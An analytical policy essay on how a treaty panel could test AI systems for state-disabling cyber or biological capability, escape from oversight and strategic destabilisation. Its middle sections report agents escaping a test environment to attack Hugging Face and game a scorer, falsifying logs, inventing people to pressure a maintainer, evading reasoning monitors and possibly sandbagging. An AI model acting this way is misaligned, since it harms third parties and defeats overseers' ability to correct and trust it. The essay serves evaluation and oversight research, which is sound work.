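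One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

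A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, but the earlier version had become stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

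These results are impressive, but the ranges are much easier to attack than a state. They have no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody has given it access. On the scale above, taking over such a network is a breach, or deep access if the company handles state secrets. Even 10 successes in 10 attempts would not show that a model could disable a government. AISI plans to add active defenders. A treaty panel would also need ranges where the attacker starts outside the network and has to keep control while people try to remove it.

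A system's score also depends on how much computation it can use. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score is a minimum. A government that wanted to disable a rival could pay for many more tokens. The panel should test at several token limits, and if the score is still rising at the highest one, it should treat that score as a minimum too.

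The change between April and May also exposes a flaw in the sample clause, which applies a determination about a model to any model derived from it. If the panel had cleared the April version of Mythos Preview, the clearance would also have covered the newer version, even though its score was twice as high. Only adverse determinations should carry over to derived models.

Harder ranges will take time to build, and models are improving quickly. AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, rated by how long they would take a human expert, and estimates the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year, though AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed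 all six every time, so the set can't measure how much better a stronger model is. If the panel orders new ranges only after its current ones have reached the same limit, it will have nothing useful to test the next model on.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model finishes a range in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. A model with a true rate of 7% would finish three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of 10 attempts, and a model with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer times about as rarely.

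| Result | True success rates compatible with it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to about 26% |
| 3 of 10 | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | About 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 100 | Up to about 3% |
| 30 of 100 | About 21% to 40% |

The rows without a success give only an upper limit on the success rate. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 10 times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A panel could therefore clear a system after 10 failures even though an attacker who used it five times would have about a 78% chance of breaking in at least once (1 − 0.74⁵).

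Mythos Preview's improvement on "The Last Ones" could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of their 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. The newer version is still probably better, since it also finished the range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

Under the sample clause, a system "can" do something if it has a realistic prospect of success. Suppose the parties define this as at least a 10% chance per attempt. Six successes in 10 attempts would show that a system meets this standard, while three would leave the question open. To clear a system, the panel would need 29 failures in a row, because a system with a 10% chance of success would fail that many times in a row just under 5% of the time. The panel should fix the number of attempts before testing begins. Otherwise a party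 could keep asking for more attempts until it got the result it wanted.

These calculations account only for luck. A hundred attempts on one range give a good estimate of how a system performs on that range, but the system might do much worse on a network with different weaknesses. If the panel can run 100 attempts, it would usually learn more from 10 attempts on each of 10 ranges. No number of failures is reassuring if the system detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

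### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Companies also judge their own models. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with the right tools, it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human help, including the most severe flaws; or
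- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI lists "hacking military or industrial systems" among the possible consequences of its Critical level, so that level is the industry's closest equivalent to a test of whether a system can compromise national security.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing. After more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach Critical.

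The evidence was uneven. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of models' ability to exploit known flaws in a browser component. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high, because Astra may have seen old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw that testers gave it and succeeded by remembering a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

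The strongest evidence came from assessments by OpenAI's experts. Astra took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-defended operating system, in both cases using flaws it had found itself.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. But Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

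That is difficult to reconcile with the Critical level, which refers to hardened systems in both of its conditions. OpenAI may mean a lower standard by "hardened" than Irregular does by "fully hardened". OpenAI's experts may also have succeeded against targets that Irregular didn't include. The published evidence supports the claim that Astra can find serious unknown flaws by itself, but there is weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems. OpenAI was probably being careful, which is reasonable for a company deciding how much protection a model needs.

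A treaty panel shouldn't expect the same caution from a company. OpenAI released Astra two days after placing it at Critical, with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, so the designation only delayed the product. If a similar finding meant a ban, the company would have a strong incentive to argue that the browser was not hardened and that two or three systems are not "many". The panel would need its own testers, and the treaty would need to list the defences that make a target hardened.

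The Critical level also measures something narrower than the ability to compromise national security. A model that can find flaws in a hundred programs might still be unable to reach a military network with no internet connection, or to keep control of the network for weeks while staff rebuild it. A Critical rating should therefore be enough for the panel to open a case, but the panel would still have to test what the model could do to the reference state.

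### Biological weapons

An engineered disease could also disable a state, but the evidence is harder to gather because testers can't release a pathogen into a simulated country. They rely on questions, computer predictions and harmless laboratory work. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, and as Critical mainly if it can help an expert develop a new one.

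OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical. Astra passed the company's threshold on three of the four tests for High and on none of the four for Critical. OpenAI based the thresholds for the three newest Critical tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so other specialists could reasonably choose different thresholds.

The tests for High also show how much of a model's capability refusals can hide. On one set of questions, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The 90% figure is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of the questions it refused wrong. A treaty panel should ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did for most of its Critical tests.

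Anthropic draws a similar line. Its CB-1 level covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. Both levels mainly concern what people could do with the model's help. The three-part test measures what a system can do autonomously, so a model that makes a novice more dangerous would not meet it. The closest match is another part of OpenAI's Critical level, which covers a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. A model that hired laboratory workers and directed every step would also count under the sample clause.

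The best direct evidence about novices is a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. The trial found no significant benefit from AI. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

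The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also tested models that were already old when the results came out. A panel could use it to argue that a model's high scores on written questions don't automatically mean it can make people competent in a laboratory, but not to clear a model from late 2026.

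### Two reported intrusions

The most alarming public claim about a real state came from Senator Mark Warner, who said at a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had needed only hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all" of the country's classified systems. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The official hearing notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from research or policy institutes and an industry group, but not Rudd. The NSA has declined to comment, so the claim rests on Warner's second-hand account.

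An unnamed US official gave a weaker version of the claim in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had found weaknesses within hours, but it had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who had quoted the stronger claim, later warned against taking it literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

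Finding a weakness becomes a breach only when somebody uses it. If Warner's version is right, Mythos gained deep access to the networks of one of the world's best-defended states, which would be strong evidence but not enough. The panel would need to know whether Mythos could have disabled those networks or only read them, what access the testers gave it at the start, and how much of the work they did themselves. If NSA staff chose the targets and combined the weaknesses, Mythos didn't act autonomously.

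The NSA will not give those details to a panel that includes experts from rival states, but the panel doesn't need them because it has to judge the model rather than the NSA's networks. It can treat Warner's remark as a reason to test Mythos against the reference state. If the American government refused to allow that test, that would be more concerning than the remark.

More than 100 security experts told the US government that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics point to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of benchmarks. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's publicity, but it wouldn't help Anthropic before a panel, because a system can meet the definition even if its competitors do too.

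In the other case, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that can use software and act over many steps. Getting into one portal is a breach, but it would not satisfy this part of the test. It would be more serious if the agent could reach millions of records or change payments. Even then, hospitals could keep treating patients and settle the bills later, so a portal failure would more likely cause disruption than disablement.

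The panel should still find out whether the agent could repeat the intrusion elsewhere. An agent would meet the standard if it could enter the systems of the health service, the tax office and the electricity companies on the same day and lock their staff out for weeks, even if each intrusion were no harder than the one at Medicare.

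## Testing whether a system can escape human oversight

The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal without permission, but nothing published suggests that OpenAI could no longer switch it off. A system can break its operators' rules without escaping their oversight. The panel has to separate misbehaviour from escape, and most of the evidence from 2026 mixes the two.

### What a panel could observe

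A system might escape human oversight by leaving the environment its operators confined it to, continuing to run where they can't stop it, avoiding detection, or resisting correction. Whether it does depends on its capability, its propensity to do so, and the opportunities that people's choices or mistakes create.

| Part of escape | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the permitted environment | Can it get past a working barrier? | Does it try when nobody has asked it to? | Did testers leave a gap, or give it internet access? |
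| Running where its developer can't stop it | Can it install a copy elsewhere and keep the copy going while people search for it? | Does it make copies unasked? | Are its weights, money and spare chips within reach? |
| Avoiding detection | Can it hide harmful steps from people and software that monitor it? | Does it hide steps that nobody told it to hide? | Was anyone watching, and did they act on alarms? |
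| Resisting correction | Can it undo or get around a shutdown, a block or retraining? | Does it work against corrections unasked? | Did anyone try to correct it? |

The treaty wording, "can autonomously … escape human oversight", requires only capability, so it covers a system that could escape even if it never tries, but not one that tries and always fails. Propensity still matters as evidence, because a system that escapes unasked has proved that it can. But good behavior in tests doesn't prove that a system can't escape, because it may only have lacked a reason to try.

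The sample clause judges a system "with its safeguards removed", which creates a problem when assessing opportunity. Safeguards include limits on access, so a tester who took the clause literally would also remove the barriers and monitors, leaving the system nothing to escape from. For this part of the test, the panel should switch off the refusals and misuse filters but keep the containment, the monitoring and the off switch.

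The panel would also need a standard for that containment. If it used each developer's own, it would classify a careless company's model as able to escape but not an identical model at a careful company. The treaty could instead describe a reference laboratory, with specified barriers, monitors, staff and shutdown procedures, much like the reference state for attacks. The sample clause also mentions the authorities of the state where the system runs, so a copy that hides on a rented computer for a day has not escaped if the police could order the owner to delete it.

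### Self-replication tests

The most direct way for a system to escape its developer's control would be to copy itself to outside computers. AISI measures parts of this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that includes tasks such as buying computing time from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests, which cover obtaining computing power and a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across these 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

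These figures measure only capability, since AISI told the models to do the tasks, and they cover separate, simplified steps. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install a copy and keep it running, which are the steps that would put a system out of reach. A system that needed four steps in a row and succeeded at each 60% of the time would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), although it could try again if nobody noticed the failures.

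According to AISI, a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. So a low score was useful evidence that a model couldn't replicate. Some models have scored above 60%, which weakens that evidence but doesn't prove that they can replicate. Those models are now more than a year old.

A treaty panel would need a test of the whole sequence. Testers could build a closed network with an imitation cloud company, put the model in a reference laboratory at one end, and have a team search for copies and delete them. The test would measure how long a copy survived. The search team is essential. In December 2026, two OpenAI models took over a hardened AISI range that had automated defences but no security staff, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter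 Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

### AISI's tests in July and September 2026

In July 2026, AI models misbehaved on the real internet during AISI's own tests. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

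In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The panel couldn't treat 21% as the chance that Mythos 5 would misbehave in a new run, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public offers of help and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

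AISI states that no agent tried to break out of the test environment. The agents reached the internet because AISI had allowed it, so the incident provides no evidence that they could get past a barrier. They did avoid detection from 25 July, when the behaviour began, until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The incident involved a containment mistake, which people corrected, and the agents showed a worrying propensity to deceive.

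Even the finding that the agents were prone to misbehave needs some qualification, because AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some instructions made the task look impossible without going beyond its intended scope. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

AISI then moved the problem into a simulation. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, testers gave each model a summary of earlier failed attempts and no internet access, and they simulated the outside projects and reviewers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only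 the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is a good sign that people could correct the system, since it gives them a chance to refuse. But no person answered Astra's requests, so the simulation can't show whether it would have obeyed a refusal.

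The 29.2% therefore measures propensity under particular conditions. Nobody was trying to stop the model, so it had no oversight to defeat. The simulated reviewer also accepted the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July refused it. The panel should ask whether Astra was more persuasive or the simulated reviewer was easier to fool.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious incident of the year, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour back to May.

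| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in a shared internal software store, and later reached the internet through it | A team noticed some of this activity |
| 26 June – 4 July | Gained administrator control of the store | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | | Took the store offline, withdrew credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
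| 8–10 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet by another route | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | | Detected suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and began containment |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything.

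OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. It had also unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to make an automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

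This is much stronger evidence of capability than AISI's July incident, because the agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past OpenAI's controls for keeping them off the internet. After fixes on 5 and 6 July blocked one route, agents also found another within days. OpenAI notes that it had trained these agents while the earlier message board and internet access existed. It may therefore have taught them the behaviour it was trying to block.

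The long delay before detection is weaker evidence of the agents' abilities. They researched ways to falsify their records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A competent response to the 27 June alert might have prevented the attack.

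The incident also does not show that the agents could keep running against OpenAI's will. The attack faded on 12 and 13 July as many of their runs ended, and nobody at OpenAI was trying to shut it down at the time. The agents seem to have left their environment through their own skill but to have operated for so long because of a human mistake. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company reached a similar view and called the incident a failure of alignment (getting models to do what people intend) as much as of security. OpenAI therefore blamed the agents' propensities as well as the opportunity it gave them.

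A wider METR study supports this reading. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that agents at the leading companies could secretly start limited rogue deployments, but that these would collapse under a thorough investigation. The panel could test whether agents can withstand an active response by repeating the OpenAI exercise in a reference laboratory where staff respond to every alarm. If agents could still reach the outside and stay there, better staffing would not be enough to contain them.

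### Hiding from monitors

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use a second program to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. When testers prompted GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases it should have flagged, according to the news site Forkast. It had caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol.

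The testers asked for this behaviour, so the result shows what the model can do. It is the clearest sign so far that a released model can defeat one form of monitoring. But operators can check what a system does as well as what it writes, and OpenAI argues that its products' system-level guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

The sample clause handles this result badly. It refers to defeating attempts "to monitor, correct or shut it down", which a strict reader could take to mean that defeating a single monitor is enough. The escape requirement could therefore cover a model that anyone can switch off. The clause should instead require that the system can keep running despite its operators' efforts to stop it. Leaving the environment, avoiding detection and resisting correction would count as ways of doing that.

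### When a system recognises the test

A system that could evade human oversight might also be able to hide that ability from its testers. To do so, it would need to recognise that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and then deliberately underperform (sandbagging). A system could also do this in a hacking test, but the problem is worse here because the panel is trying to measure the same skill that the system would use to distort the result.

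Models have been able to recognise many tests since at least 2025. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work, which is the kind of test the panel would rely on.

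Work from 2026 suggests that hiding a test from an agent is difficult. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. AISI also named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results for Astra. On 9 September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to warn that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should weigh it against the findings on evaluation awareness. The card has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how testers will grade it. None of these findings provides a rate that the panel could use to correct a score.

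A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of propensity and capability differently. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would in reality because good behaviour earns a good grade. It may also behave worse because nothing it does there can hurt anyone. A propensity score could therefore be wrong in either direction. In a capability test, a model can hide a skill but can't easily fake one, provided testers check that it didn't cheat. A model that gets out of the reference laboratory has therefore shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

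A clean test result can be weak evidence that a system can't escape human oversight, because a system that can escape may recognise the test and pass it. Suppose the panel initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can escape, and its test wrongly flags 5% of the systems that can't. If the test misses 20% of the systems that can, a clean result lowers the panel's estimate to about 2%. If those systems recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 9.5%, so the panel would learn almost nothing from months of testing.

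So far, there is little evidence that models sandbag without being told to. AISI's trends report confirms that models told to underperform can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. An automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts from AISI's past tests found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though a few noticed the test and acted differently. The search covered models from 2025 or earlier, and a monitor that reads written reasoning will miss anything a model leaves out. Astra can evade such monitors, so a similar search would now be less reassuring.

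### Checking a clean result

The panel could rely less on test scores by examining the developer's internal records, namely transcripts with the written reasoning, training histories, security alerts and staff responses. Scores can overstate or understate a model's skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may raise a model's score above its actual skill, and the panel would have to read the transcripts to detect it.

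The Hugging Face investigation is the best precedent for this kind of access, but it was still narrow. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process.

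According to The Decoder, METR has since called for much more extensive investigations that can establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A treaty inspector with six days could establish what happened, but probably not what caused it.

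Even full access has limits, because a system may have altered the records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only on a small scale. The treaty should require developers to store logs on separate equipment that the tested system can't reach. Inspectors could then compare the logs with independent records, such as network traffic and computing bills. A mismatch or an unexplained gap in the logs would itself be evidence.

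Incidents outside staged tests provide a different check, since the system is less likely to be performing for its testers, though AISI still can't say how far its July agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Incident evidence is also badly skewed, because a successful escape might never be reported. Companies with good monitoring would report more incidents than companies with none, and so would look more dangerous. If the parties punish developers for reporting near misses, developers will stop reporting them.

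Testers can also check their methods by training models to underperform, or "sandbag", and counting how many the methods catch. AISI found that probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity, worked well on small models. Monitors that read only a model's output became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task, partly because sandbagging can be hard for monitors to distinguish from an honest mistake. Models that had learned to imitate a weaker model were harder to catch than models told to underperform.

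AISI used an "auditing game" in December 2025 to test ten methods for detecting models that hide their abilities. One team trained some models to do this, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Brief further training on a correct example restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so it is a poor way to tell the two apart.

That drawback matters much less for a treaty panel. The panel has to find out what a system can do, and the sample clause already counts abilities that a skilled team could add with a small amount of training. The panel should therefore retrain a copy of every model that passes, test the copy again, and use the higher score. However, a model that testers trained to sandbag may differ from one that learned to sandbag by itself. A stronger system might also resist the retraining, and resistance to correction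 is among the things the panel is trying to detect.

If a cleared model later did things in ordinary use that it had failed to do in tests, the parties would have reason to doubt the test results. The developer would usually notice first, so the treaty should require it to report any such discrepancy within days.

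## Judging whether a system can upend international stability

Testers can measure whether a model can disable a reference state or keep running when the staff of a reference laboratory try to stop it, and they should get much the same result whoever owns the model. But whether a system upends international stability, the third part of the test, depends on who holds the system, how far it has spread and how other governments react, so no test of the model alone can settle the question.

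### What "stability" means

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, generally discusses "stability" in terms of conflict between states. It adds that advanced AI might also disturb economies and institutions without causing such conflict. People also use the word to mean a steady balance of power. An AI that doubled one country's economic growth would upset that balance, but a treaty against it would prohibit commercial success.

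A treaty should therefore use a narrow meaning, under which a system upends stability if it greatly raises the chance that states will go to war or that one will subjugate another.

Even on this meaning, it matters who holds the system. A model that worries no other state when a small neutral country has it could alarm many if a great power had it. It may not reassure other states that a company holds the model rather than its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as evidence of American state power. A state's intentions can also change, so a rival that trusts its present government may not trust the next one, even if the model is the same.

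### How a system might upend it

Strategists worry most about a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but they could still threaten nuclear retaliation. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", its rivals could no longer make that threat.

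Nuclear deterrence works because a state that suffers a first strike can strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might remove this ability by locating submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that stops whatever survives. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the Kreps and Brundage collection, thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 weapons, and failures were independent, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The rival could also add decoys, or smuggle weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

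Fearon makes a strong case that AI won't give anyone a reliable first strike, but a system could still make war more likely. He accepts that AI might improve the odds that a first strike would succeed, and that states might take costly and dangerous steps to restore their deterrent. In a crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike. A panel that asked only whether a system could disarm a nuclear power would miss these effects. If nuclear states began dispersing their launchers or building new ways to deliver warheads soon after the panel cleared a system, the panel would have reason to doubt its decision.

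A state might also launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop a rival's progress before anyone has an advantage. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. However, in another chapter of the collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. He adds that China might prefer to let American companies develop the technology and then apply it better.

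Spreading a system widely removes some of these dangers and creates others. If anyone can download a model, no state has a monopoly and rivals gain little by bombing one data centre. But terrorists can download it too, and Fearon considers their access to biological and chemical weapons a bigger danger than war between great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that power and water companies often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, which favours attackers. A panel using the narrow meaning of stability might conclude that open release had made the world more stable, because it would count terrorism only where an attack risked setting states against each other.

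### The sabotage argument and its critics

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival seek dominance by building a superintelligence. A state that kept control of one would have its rivals at its mercy, and a state that lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, which they can do because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. Every state can foresee this, which should deter them all from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

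A state would escalate its sabotage as needed, starting with spying, then secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then openly launching cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and as a last resort firing missiles at data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI. The paper presents this standoff as already the default. It argues that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to work, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

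Critics object that states wouldn't know when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines one proposed red line, the point at which AI systems conduct AI research without people. It argues that a rival would struggle to detect this and would have very little time left to respond. Progress towards that point is also gradual, so no single step clearly crosses the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains that governments could make mistakes in both directions. They might see a bid for superintelligence in a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service, or they might count chips carefully and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors.

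MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects down. MIRI concedes that the sample is small. It recommends drawing red lines much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power.

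In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap, so that no single moment gives one state total control. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that mutual threats of sabotage could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also defend ambiguous red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But they accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches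 people at most tasks) would not shape rivals' expectations.

Their point about the race is fair, but the comparison with infrastructure is weaker. Everyone can see a national power cut, while a government would have to infer a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory from incomplete intelligence. The panel doesn't need to decide whether sabotage would work, though, because stability depends on whether a frightened government would try it.

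### When the finding changes the facts

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat. Mazarr, who disagrees with them about nearly everything else, also thinks perceptions matter at least as much as reality. A system that governments believe to be superintelligent could therefore destabilise the world whether or not it is. If the panel applied the third part literally, it might have to rule against a mediocre system because governments feared it.

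If the word "autonomously" applies to all three parts, the panel does not have to count attacks that governments launch on each other over a rumour, because the governments chose to attack and the system did nothing. But this reading also excludes the preventive attacks that many strategists consider the most likely cause of war over AI.

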